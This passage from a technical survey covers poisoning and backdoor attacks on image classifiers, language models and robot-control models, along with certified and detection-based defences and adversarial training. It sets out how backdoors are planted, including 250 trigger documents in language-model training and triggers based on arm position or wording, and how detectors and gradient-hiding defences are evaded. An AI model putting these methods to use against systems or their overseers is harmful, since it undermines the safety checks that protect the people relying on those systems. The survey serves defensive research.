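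This gives much better results because each model needs few labels. With 400 parts, the vote classified 95.8% of the German signs correctly, and at least half of the test pictures withstood 176 false labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts gave an accuracy of 89.0% and withstood 392 false labels. Relabelling a few hundred "50" signs as "80" could still exceed the guarantee for traffic signs, though the attack would not necessarily succeed.

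Developers also have to decide what counts as one record. A driver who uploads a short film of a falsified sign may contribute hundreds of pictures, far more than the 20 changes in the table. If the hash function uses the driver's identity instead of the pixels, all of a driver's pictures end up in the same part, and the certificate then covers a certain number of dishonest drivers, however many pictures each one uploads. This only helps if an attacker cannot easily open many accounts.

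### Letting the parts overlap

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) tightens the guarantee by using each record more than once. The method splits the data into k·d small parts, copies each part into d of k·d larger sets, and trains one model on each set. The share of the data that each model learns from and the share of models that each record influences are both still 1/k.

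The improvement comes from checking how the d models that share a record vote. With k = 50 and d = 4, there are 200 models and each record reaches four of them. Suppose two of the four vote for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for something else. If a bad record makes all four vote for the runner-up, the gap between winner and runner-up narrows by 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes. The original formula in effect uses the maximum of eight.

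With 100 parts and d = 32, the share of German signs that the vote classified correctly with a guarantee against 15 changes rose from 30.2% to 35.0%, the largest gain in any of the tests. With 50 parts and ten changes, that share rose from 74.2% to 76.3%. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. But these gains required 32 times as many networks (3,200 and 1,600 respectively), too many for a computer in a vehicle.

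### How much poison could any method tolerate?

In a second paper, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture an upper limit on the number of poisoned records any defence can tolerate. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean records to classify a given input reliably, the conjectured limit for a training set of N records is N/n, up to a constant factor.

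For example, if a model needs at least 800 training pictures to learn to read a certain sign, a collection of 40,000 can tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned pictures, a random sample of 800 contains one on average, so it becomes difficult to draw a sample that is entirely clean. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified kinds of task, including one in which each class follows a normal distribution, but not for image recognition in general.

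If the conjecture is true, no method can improve on Deep Partition Aggregation by more than a constant factor. Deep Partition Aggregation can divide N training records into N/n parts of n records each, for example 40,000 pictures into 50 parts of 800. If the winner leads by a fixed share of the votes, the certificate grows in proportion to the number of parts. The constant still matters in practice, since a lead of 22 votes out of 50 gives a certificate of 11 rather than 50.

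A defence that labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures seemed to contradict the conjecture, because it tolerated more poisoned data than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. If the conjecture is right, comparing similar pictures must need less data than training a network. Wang and colleagues replaced the networks in Deep Partition Aggregation with such comparisons, and the method became about as robust as that defence.

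In practice, this favours models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues used data augmentation, which creates extra training pictures by distorting or recolouring existing ones. The CIFAR-10 models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the traffic-sign models a quarter to a third as much. The training data could therefore be split into more, smaller parts, which doubled the number of changes the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it for traffic signs, at similar accuracy. The vote needs more networks, but far fewer than Finite Aggregation with d = 32. Starting from a pretrained network could reduce the data needed even further, provided that nobody has compromised that network.

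### Calculating what poison does to a model

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that one bad record is enough to change a model's vote, but most models are harder to change. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many false labels it would take to switch each model's vote to each of the other answers, and then find the fewest that would overturn the majority. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, the current winner wins ties, and switching any vote takes 20 false labels. An attacker would have to switch three votes, which takes 60 false labels, so the result withstands 59, while the original formula guarantees only two.

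The difficulty is finding the number for each model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can do this exactly for infinitely wide neural networks, because a simple formula describes them. If there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a setting called regularisation is strong enough, the output for an input x is the sign of

Σ yᵢ · Q(xᵢ, x)

where yᵢ is the label of training picture i and Q measures how strongly that picture influences the output for x. The attacker's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most. If six pictures contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is 10. Flipping the first label lowers it to 4, and flipping the second lowers it to −2. The output therefore withstands exactly one false label. For a network of ordinary width, this is an approximation that improves as the network gets wider.

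On CIFAR-10, with the same type of model, the vote withstood a median of 219 false labels when the training data was split into ten parts and 173 when it was split into 1,000. A single model trained on all the data did better than either at high numbers of false labels and kept some guarantees up to 1,000 false labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether partitioning helps at all if the underlying model is robust. Their results don't settle this, because Levine and Feizi reached a median of 392 false labels with 1,000 parts and a different model. That median also covers all test pictures, while the median of 219 covers only those that the vote classified correctly.

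Sosnin and colleagues also train a single model, but their method works for ordinary networks and for other kinds of poisoning. During training, it tracks the lowest and highest values each weight could have reached under any permitted attack. If the finished model gives the same answer for all weights within these ranges, no such attack can have changed that answer.

Suppose each step of training limits the contribution of each of 1,000 records to between −1 and 1, averages the contributions, and multiplies the average by 0.1. An attacker who controls ten of the records can shift a weight by at most 0.1 × 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.002 in one step. Over 100 steps, these shifts can add up to 0.2. The total possible shift is larger, because the honest records' contributions depend on the weights, which the attacker may already have shifted.

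These ranges quickly become too wide. For a small model with ten weights, the fast calculation took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes, and exact calculations soon become impractical for larger models. On handwritten digits, the fast method took seconds, while Deep Partition Aggregation needed about 20 hours to train 3,000 models but gave the stronger guarantee in every comparison.

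Abstract Gradient Training has the advantage of handling numerical outputs, such as a steering angle. Sosnin and colleagues trained a steering network on five real driving videos, then adapted it to a sixth with difficult lighting. They assumed that an attacker could falsify some of the sixth video's steering angles, each by a limited amount. The adaptation reduced the steering error when no angles were falsified. The guaranteed limit on the error grew with the number of falsified angles and depended strongly on how far the attacker could change each one.

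### Controllers that learn from recordings

A controller can also learn a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, from recordings of earlier drives or production runs in which every action has a score, or reward. This is called offline reinforcement learning. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extend partitioning to such policies. They assign whole recordings to parts, train one policy on each part, and let the policies vote on every action, such as braking or changing lane.

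The vote is vulnerable when the policies are almost evenly divided. COPA can strengthen it by adding up the votes from the last few moments. Suppose 50 policies now favour one action by only two votes, after favouring it by 30 votes at each of the previous three moments. The current vote alone withstands one added or removed recording. Over all four moments, the lead is 92 votes, and one poisoned policy can reduce it by at most eight, so the combined vote withstands 11 such changes.

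Adding up votes over time only helps when the right action rarely changes. In tests, it improved the guarantees in Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, but in Highway, a driving simulation, voting separately at each moment was often better. Older votes could also delay an emergency stop, because the policies cast them before there was a reason to brake.

Guaranteeing individual actions is not enough, because a single changed action can lead to situations that would not otherwise occur. COPA therefore also calculates the lowest total reward that a given number of poisoned recordings could cause, by following every sequence of actions that the poisoned policies could choose. This requires a fixed list of actions and an environment without chance events, so it does not suit a car in real traffic.

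Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove both restrictions. They use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that the result depends very little on any few records. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, the expected reward J after poisoning satisfies

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · ( J(clean) − b·δ )

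where ε and δ describe how much the trained policy can depend on the poisoned records. For a clean reward of 80 out of 100, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed reward is about 48.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the guaranteed reward was still at least half of the original with up to 7% of the data poisoned. They give the corresponding figure for COPA as 0.008%. This is a big advance, but the guarantee concerns the average reward, so a policy can meet it and still crash in some situations. Liu and colleagues also offer guarantees for individual actions, which hold with high probability and are more relevant to safety.

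### Does the attacker need a share of the data or a fixed number of records?

A guarantee against 20 bad records gives little protection if attackers can easily insert thousands. That ability would matter less if attackers always needed to control a certain percentage of the data, because developers could then reduce the share of bad records by collecting more honest ones.

Diluting poisoned records with more clean data does not seem to protect language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added training documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model respond to the phrase with gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016%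 of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Anthropic says the main finding applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Whether it also applies to sign readers or controllers is an open question.

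The finding does not contradict the Lethal Dose Conjecture, because the conjecture describes the best possible defence and Souly and colleagues used ordinary training with no defence. Clean text also contains no examples of the trigger phrase, so adding more of it teaches the model little about how to respond to the trigger.

Partitioning could protect against poisoning better than its certificate guarantees. If 250 poisoned records were spread evenly over 50 parts, each model would be trained on five of them. If each model needed about 250 to learn the backdoor, an attacker would have to place 250 in each of 26 parts, about 6,500 in total, to control a majority. This estimate is rough, but it shows how conservative the certificate's assumption is that one poisoned record can corrupt a model.

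However, placing thousands of bad records can be cheap. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), attackers could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web pictures, for about $60. Such a collection lists web addresses, so someone who takes over an address can replace the picture behind it. A manufacturer that uses only pictures from its own vehicles is much harder to attack in this way.

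### Fleets and factories that train together

In federated learning, vehicles or factories keep their data to themselves, and the central server normally averages their updates. A single dishonest participant can then push the average as far as it likes. Suppose four honest cars propose changing a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a fifth sends −50:

| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result |
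|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five | −9.14 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest value and averages the rest | 1.0 |
| Krum | Takes the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

The server applies the median and the trimmed mean to each weight separately, whereas Krum chooses one participant's entire update. If up to f of the n participants may be dishonest, Krum adds up, for each update, the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, then picks the update with the lowest total. Its guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants, so five are enough to tolerate one dishonest participant.

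Krum compares updates by their total distance from one another, so in a large model it can miss a large change to a single weight. If honest updates vary independently by about 0.1 in each of a million weights, two of them are typically about 141 apart. An attacker who changes one weight by 20 in an otherwise normal update increases this distance only to about 143.

Several dishonest participants can also distort the median without sending any unusual value. Suppose 80 honest cars each propose a change to a weight. Their proposals vary because the cars have seen different roads, and they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 20 cars all send −0.15. Almost a third of the honest cars send lower values than that, so the server has no reason to exclude the 20. The median of all 100 values is about −0.06, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.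 The attack becomes easier towards the end of training, when the useful changes are small but the differences between cars remain.

The server can look for such attackers by tracking each participant over many rounds. If an honest car's deviations are random, averaging them over 25 rounds reduces their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1. A dishonest car that always sends 0.25 less than the honest average would then stand out by 2.5 standard deviations. But honest cars can also differ permanently. A car that drives mostly on snow will keep sending unusual updates, and excluding it would remove data that the other cars lack.

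Redundant computation avoids this problem by giving several workers the same data. In DRACO, 2s + 1 workers calculate each gradient, so a majority is honest even if s of them are not. For example, the server can tolerate two dishonest workers out of 15 by forming three groups of five. All honest workers in a group get exactly the same result, so the server can identify even a tiny falsification. The trained model is therefore the same as if all workers had been honest.

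To achieve this precision while tolerating 20 dishonest workers, DRACO must calculate every gradient 41 times. The workers also need access to the same data and must round numbers identically. DRACO therefore suits a company's own computing centre better than a fleet of cars that keep their recordings private. It also offers no protection against poisoned records, because honest workers will all calculate the same harmful gradient from them.

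A fleet can instead use partitioning, in which the manufacturer assigns each car to one of 50 groups by serial number, each group trains its own model, and the 50 models vote. A dishonest car can influence only its own group's model, whatever updates it sends. If the leading answer wins by 34 votes to 12 and would also win a tie, it withstands 11 dishonest cars. A manipulated car counts only once, unlike an altered picture, because it stays in the same group. The guarantee depends on secure serial numbers, since an attacker who can register invented cars could place one in every group.

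## What protects a robot whose pretrained model may already be compromised?

Partitioned training limits the harm from bad records, but only if the robot's builder controls the training from the start. Many builders instead begin with a large model that someone else trained.

### How one model learns to move a robot

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, describe how such a model controls an arm with six joints. One part of the network processes the camera image, another processes an instruction such as "Open the drawer", and a third processes the angles of the joints. The network merges the results and calculates the next movement:

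a = π(I, T, s)

Here, I is the image, T the text, s the joint angles, a the movement and π the model. The model repeats this calculation in every control cycle.

The model learns by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint angles and movements, and training makes the recorded movements more probable in similar situations. The developer first trains the model on a very large collection of these demonstrations. The user then trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on a small number of demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. Guo and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task.

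Users can check their own recordings, but Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustVLA* that users cannot audit the process that produced the pretrained model. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to retrain models with billions of weights from scratch. Users could still split the fine-tuning data and fine-tune a separate model on each part, but splitting 100 recordings into 50 parts would leave only two per model, and all 50 models would inherit any flaw in the pretrained one.

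Robots built on the same base model can inherit the same backdoor, so they are not independent versions. Fu and colleagues tested INFUSE, an attack that plants a backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes. After further training on clean demonstrations, the model completed 97.6% of one set of tasks without the trigger and none with it. If three factories each fine-tuned this model on their own clean data, all three robots would probably fail at the same trigger, and so would a vote among them. The evidence for this shared failure is indirect, because Fu and colleagues did not compare several robots derived from one base model.

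### What the attacks achieve

Most experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four suites, with ten tasks each, test spatial relations, different objects, different goals and long tasks.

BadVLA, an attack from 2025, makes a robot fail when a small patch appears in the camera image. When Fu and colleagues reproduced the attack on OpenVLA, a widely used open model, the success rate in all four test suites was 94–99% without the patch and zero with it.

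State Backdoor uses the arm's starting position as its trigger, so it needs no visible object. Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the recordings and tested five models on five tasks with a real arm. The robot failed in 89.5–98.3% of triggered trials, compared with 54–76% for BadVLA, whose patch is sensitive to lighting and viewpoint. Some of these failures would have happened without the trigger, since the weakest model also failed in about a fifth of normal trials. The attacker must be able to set the starting position, as a maintenance technician could.

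It is easier to make a robot fail than to make it do a task the attacker chose. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) redirected whole tasks, making the robot pick up the attacker's object and place it on a plate although the instruction had not changed. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, four models completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of triggered simulations, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack. When the trigger was present, a real robot arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its own in 72. Without the trigger, it still failed at its own task in 32 of 80 trials.

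The 1% figure comes from an attack in which Huang and colleagues also controlled the fine-tuning procedure, so it applies to a dishonest company that adapts models for others. It does not show that a stranger could do the same by slipping a few recordings into a dataset.

### Why the older remedies fail

Fine-pruning, a standard remedy for backdoors in image classifiers, removes neurons suspected of carrying the backdoor. When Guo and colleagues removed up to 10% of the neurons, the State Backdoor attack still worked more than 90% of the time, and normal performance declined. In Fu and colleagues' tests against the INFUSE attack, fine-pruning damaged normal performance so badly that the model completed only 43% of normal runs in the object suite and almost none in the other three.

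Further training on clean demonstrations is gentler but gives weak protection. After 5,000 steps, Huang and colleagues' backdoor still redirected 73.4% of runs, down from 86.4%, and the success rate in normal runs fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. Blurring or compressing the images had a similar effect.

Another approach compares the model with a clean copy of its base and resets the parts that differ most. After Fu and colleagues reset a fifth of the parts, the trigger still prevented 99.9% of normal successes in the BadVLA attack and 60.1% in the INFUSE attack. This approach also requires a trustworthy copy of the base model, which a user does not have if the base is compromised.

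### Bera: remove the suspicious region and redraw it

Two newer defences repair the camera image before the robot acts on it, without changing the model's weights. Both rely on how the model processes images. It divides an image into small regions and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of layers, where attention weights determine how strongly each token influences the others. Li and colleagues found that a trigger hardly changes attention in the early layers, but in later layers shifts it from the object the robot should grasp to the trigger itself.

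Their defence, Bera, works in three steps:

1. It compares each token b with tokens from successful, trigger-free runs. If μ is their average and Σ describes how their numbers vary together, the distance is s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ). A token whose distance exceeds a threshold is suspicious.
2. It groups the tokens by the attention they receive in the later layers and picks out the group that receives the most. Only tokens that are suspicious on both counts count as part of a trigger.
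3. It blanks out those regions, and a separate network redraws them from the rest of the picture. The robot then acts on the redrawn image.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, and four tasks, such as grasping a can. They ran 30 trials per setting. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view. Without a defence, it caused the attacker's dangerous movement in 90–97% of trials. With Bera, this fell to 3–7% for OpenVLA and 3–13% for DexGraspVLA. The normal success rate fell by at most one trial in 30.

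Bera does not always restore the right movement when it prevents the dangerous one. With Bera, DexGraspVLA performed its proper task in 74% of triggered trials, against 34% with the best older defence. All three steps matter. Bera scored 87.5 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and normal performance, but only 57.5 with a random choice of tokens in place of the first step, and 68.3 with the regions left blank. Li and colleagues report no timings, so it is unclear whether Bera is fast enough for a quick control loop.

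### TrustVLA: watch the model's uncertainty

TrustVLA adds an alarm, so it searches for a trigger only when something looks wrong. At every layer, it converts each token into an amount of evidence E, which is large when the token strongly favours some of the model's V possible output words. The uncertainty of the token is then

U = V / (E + 2V)

In a normal scene, uncertainty varies from region to region. Fu and colleagues found that a trigger makes it nearly uniform, which they attribute to a shared signal that raises the evidence everywhere. For example, if two regions have evidence of V and 4V, their uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/6, a difference of 0.17. If a trigger multiplies the evidence in both by ten, the uncertainties become 1/12 and 1/42, and the difference shrinks to 0.06.

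The alarm combines this loss of contrast with two other signs, unusually strong evidence and unusual variation in the first layer. The threshold comes from normal runs only, so the user needs no example of the attack. A handful of runs is too few, however, as the false-alarm rate in one check fell from 17% with five calibration samples to 2.5% with 40.

After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for image regions that receive relatively more attention in the later layers than overall. It covers each one and recalculates the alarm score. If covering a small region, at most about 6% of the image, brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills that region in from its surroundings. Otherwise, it reports a fault so that the robot can stop.

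The table shows how often OpenVLA completed its task, with 500 runs per figure. With the trigger and no defence, it never did.

| LIBERO suite | BadVLA: no trigger, no defence | BadVLA: no trigger, TrustVLA | BadVLA: trigger, TrustVLA | INFUSE: no trigger, no defence | INFUSE: no trigger, TrustVLA | INFUSE: trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
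| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Long | 94.0% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

On average, BadVLA kept 7.0% of its effect and INFUSE 2.2%. The alarm missed 11 of 4,000 triggered runs and never went off in 4,000 normal ones. Most of the remaining BadVLA failures happened because the system covered the wrong area or too little of the trigger. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the patch's exact location, the average success rate with the trigger present rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

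Results were less favourable in a test on a real arm with a different model, π0.5. In a task with toy strawberries, the compromised robot succeeded in 17 of 30 normal runs. When the trigger was present, it succeeded in one run without the defence and 15 with it. In a block-stacking task, it succeeded in 28 normal runs, one triggered run without the defence and 24 triggered runs with it.

OpenVLA takes a little over 100 milliseconds to calculate a movement. The alarm adds 6 to 21 milliseconds in normal runs, which is acceptable for slow handling tasks. In triggered runs, the added delay averages 16 to 50 milliseconds, but it includes long pauses. The search ran in only 3–8% of calculations, so each search must take roughly 0.4 seconds.

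Both defences need access to the model's internal values. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but the buyer of a sealed product may not.

### Results on other attacks

Fu and colleagues tested two attacks that make the robot fail. *TMT* (2026) adds two that produce more orderly behaviour. GoBA redirects the robot to the physical object that triggers the attack, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper when a red dot and a certain word appear together. The comparison also includes a new detector, which learns what normal tokens look like and how they normally change from one layer to the next. All detectors learned from normal runs of three tasks, then monitored seven others.

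| Attack | TrustVLA: triggered runs detected | TrustVLA: false alarms in normal runs | *TMT*: triggered runs detected | *TMT*: false alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 18.0% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

Against GoBA, TrustVLA raised alarms more often in normal runs than in triggered ones. Even after learning from all the tasks, it detected only 18.6% of GoBA runs and 10.0% of DropVLA runs, so unfamiliar tasks do not explain the failure. The developers of the rival detector tested their own adaptation of TrustVLA, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the adaptation did reproduce TrustVLA's success against BadVLA. A plausible explanation for the weak detection is that a robot steadily fetching the wrong object shows fewer internal signs of an attack than one moving aimlessly.

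The new detector can't choose which layers to watch until it has seen a first suspicious run on a familiar task. On DropVLA, it raised the alarm almost six calculations after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot may have dropped what it was holding. *TMT* also describes a way to retrain the model to ignore the trigger, which restored success to 92–96%. This retraining requires pictures that contain the trigger, so it helps only after somebody has found it.

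### Backdoors with an off switch

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) studies backdoors that activate only when several conditions are met at once and that a particular word in the instruction can suppress. In two of the three variants, the attack depends on the arm's starting position and one word, and a different word restores normal behaviour even from the same starting position. An engineer who repeats a failed task with different wording might therefore see nothing wrong.

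On SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million weights, these two variants produced the attacker's movement in 63–71% of triggered cases and never when the second word was present. The robot still completed 83–91% of normal tasks. A standard outlier detector flagged 1–18% of the variants' triggered movements, compared with 96–98% of State Backdoor's. The attack success rates are for single predicted movements, not failed tasks, and the demonstration on a physical arm was scripted and did not use a poisoned model.

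Two other checks caught both backdoor variants on SmolVLA. The first compares the overall pattern of movements with normal operation, and the second repeats the same input. On OpenVLA, the first check missed the backdoors and the second caught them in three of the four LIBERO suites, but the attacks were also weaker there, at 24–50%.

Syeda and Elmahallawy did not test Bera or TrustVLA. They argue that a trigger without any visual part lies outside the scope of defences like Bera, and this follows from how Bera works, since redrawing the picture changes neither the joint angles nor the instruction. The known triggers differ in how well a visual defence can deal with them:

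| Trigger | Can a visual defence remove it? |
|---|---|
| A patch or pattern foreign to the scene | Usually; Bera and TrustVLA both did |
| An object that suits the scene | Less reliably; Bera did worse with a red bottle cap than with a checkerboard |
| A change to the whole image, such as a colour filter | No; at best, TrustVLA can raise the alarm and stop the robot |
| The arm's starting position | No |
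| A word in the instruction | No |

Simple precautions could help with the last two. An operator can move the arm to a verified starting position before each task and accept only instructions from a fixed list. Speed and force limits enforced outside the model apply regardless of the trigger, but they would not stop a robot from gently picking up the wrong object.

### An attacker who knows the defence

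Neither Li and colleagues nor *TMT* reports a test against an attacker who knows about the defence. Fu and colleagues ran a small one, training BadVLA models with an added penalty that pushed the signs TrustVLA monitors towards their normal values. TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs without a false alarm, and the trigger prevented at most 6.3% of normal successes.

This is weak evidence of robustness. Fu and colleagues tried only two strengths of the penalty, with 50 triggered runs each in a single suite. The penalty targeted the alarm but not the search for the trigger. An attacker would keep adjusting after two failed attempts. Most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Fu and colleagues exclude attackers who imitate normal evidence and prevent the search from succeeding.

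An informed attacker may not need to imitate normal evidence. GoBA and DropVLA appeared in 2025, before TrustVLA, so they were not designed to evade it. If the results in *TMT* hold up, using one of these attacks would be enough to get past TrustVLA's alarm most of the time.

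## Which protective layers hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Researchers have attacked the protective layers for image classifiers much harder than the newer defences for robots. Some of these layers act during training, while others clean the input, limit how strongly the network reacts to it, or check the result. In most tests, the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

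### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that the attacker could make within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and y for the correct label, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, solve this with two nested loops. The inner loop attacks the picture with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, starting from a small random change. The outer loop adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly. The next attack targets the adjusted network, so the attacks adapt as the defence changes.

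The inner loop makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network also learned from 300 million artificial pictures. It classified 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

The best result has risen only slightly since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary network scores 99.5% on unaltered pictures. The averages are lower:

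| Pictures and budget | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of an ordinary network of the same design, or of a similar design where Bunzel found no exact match. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points.

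More computing power will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take 25,000 of today's fastest chips about 3,000 years. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. Some changes within the attack budget make a horse look like something else, so part of the remaining gap is a flaw in the benchmark.

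Adversarial training suits a vehicle computer because the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. However, larger networks are more robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of size using networks with up to 316 million weights. A small on-board computer may be limited to a smaller, less robust network.

The budget is a bigger problem, because a sticker changes a few pixels completely instead of every pixel by 3%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends measuring changes in several ways, because a single measure can miss a model's worst failures. Developers can also include stickers in the inner loop. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that training on realistic physical attacks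 has worked in controlled settings, but the protection often fails to carry over to new weather or unfamiliar objects.

In a plant, the process limits what an attacker can falsify. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who falsifies a tank's level must stay below the highest level the gauge can report. A perturbation budget for training should therefore use each sensor's units and limits.

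The same objective can train a control policy. The inner loop falsifies the sensor readings to minimize the total reward over a whole run, and the outer loop improves the policy against such runs. This is harder than defending single images, because each false reading also affects which situations the machine encounters next. Most measured results come from video games and simulated robots. For drones with falsified sensor data, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that SpecGuard has a recovery rate of 92%, with a 15% loss in performance. SpecGuard combines a controller that keeps to the mission's requirements with detection and filtering, so the figure does not measure the benefit of robust training alone.

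### Layers that only hide the gradient

Many other layers looked better than adversarial training when their developers first tested them. These layers stopped the attack algorithm from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed.

Defensive distillation was an early example. The developer trains a network, records the probabilities it gives to each label, and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them. During both rounds of training, the program divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It skips this division when the network is in use. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), defensive distillation reduced the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%.

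Omitting the division causes the effect. Suppose T is 100 and the second network has learned to give "80" a lead of 4 over "30" after the division. In use, without the division, the lead is 400. The probability of "30" is about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a 32-bit calculation rounds to zero. The gradient is also zero, so an attack that uses the gradient has no direction to follow.

Defensive distillation does not hold against an attacker who knows about it. The defense trains a network with the inputs to its final softmax layer divided by a constant, then removes the division in use, which leaves gradients too small for some attacks to work. An attacker can restore the division. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this, made two other small changes to an existing attack, and got the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of handwritten digits.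 Their new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every picture.

Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. They describe three ways in which a layer can hide the gradient, and a remedy for each:

| What hides the gradient | How the attacker gets around it |
|---|---|
| A step with no usable gradient, such as rounding colours | Run the step normally, but treat it as if it changed nothing when calculating the gradient |
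| Random changes to the picture or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of calculations that makes the gradient vanish or explode | Search only among pictures that the chain leaves unchanged |

The first remedy works because a cleaning step g is meant to leave a picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore use the classifier's own gradient at the cleaned picture:

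∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), calculated at z = g(x)

The approximation is rough, but over many steps the errors largely average out. With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. Adversarial training, one of the two exceptions, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what its developers had reported.

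Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

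The majority vote among three traffic-sign readers showed the last of these signs under PGD. A defence that shows none of these signs can still have a hidden gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test.

The lesson has spread slowly. Shafique and colleagues still listed gradient masking as a countermeasure after Athalye and colleagues had published these results. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen newer defences. Carlini (2024) reported in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that a defence accepted at this top security conference had a bug in its test code, and that changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

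### Cleaning the input

Compression and simple denoising clean the camera image before it reaches the network. They remove fine detail, and with it some of the attacker's changes, and are fast enough for even a short control cycle. But an attacker who knows the cleaning step can use the approximation above, and one defence of this kind was among those that fell to 0%.

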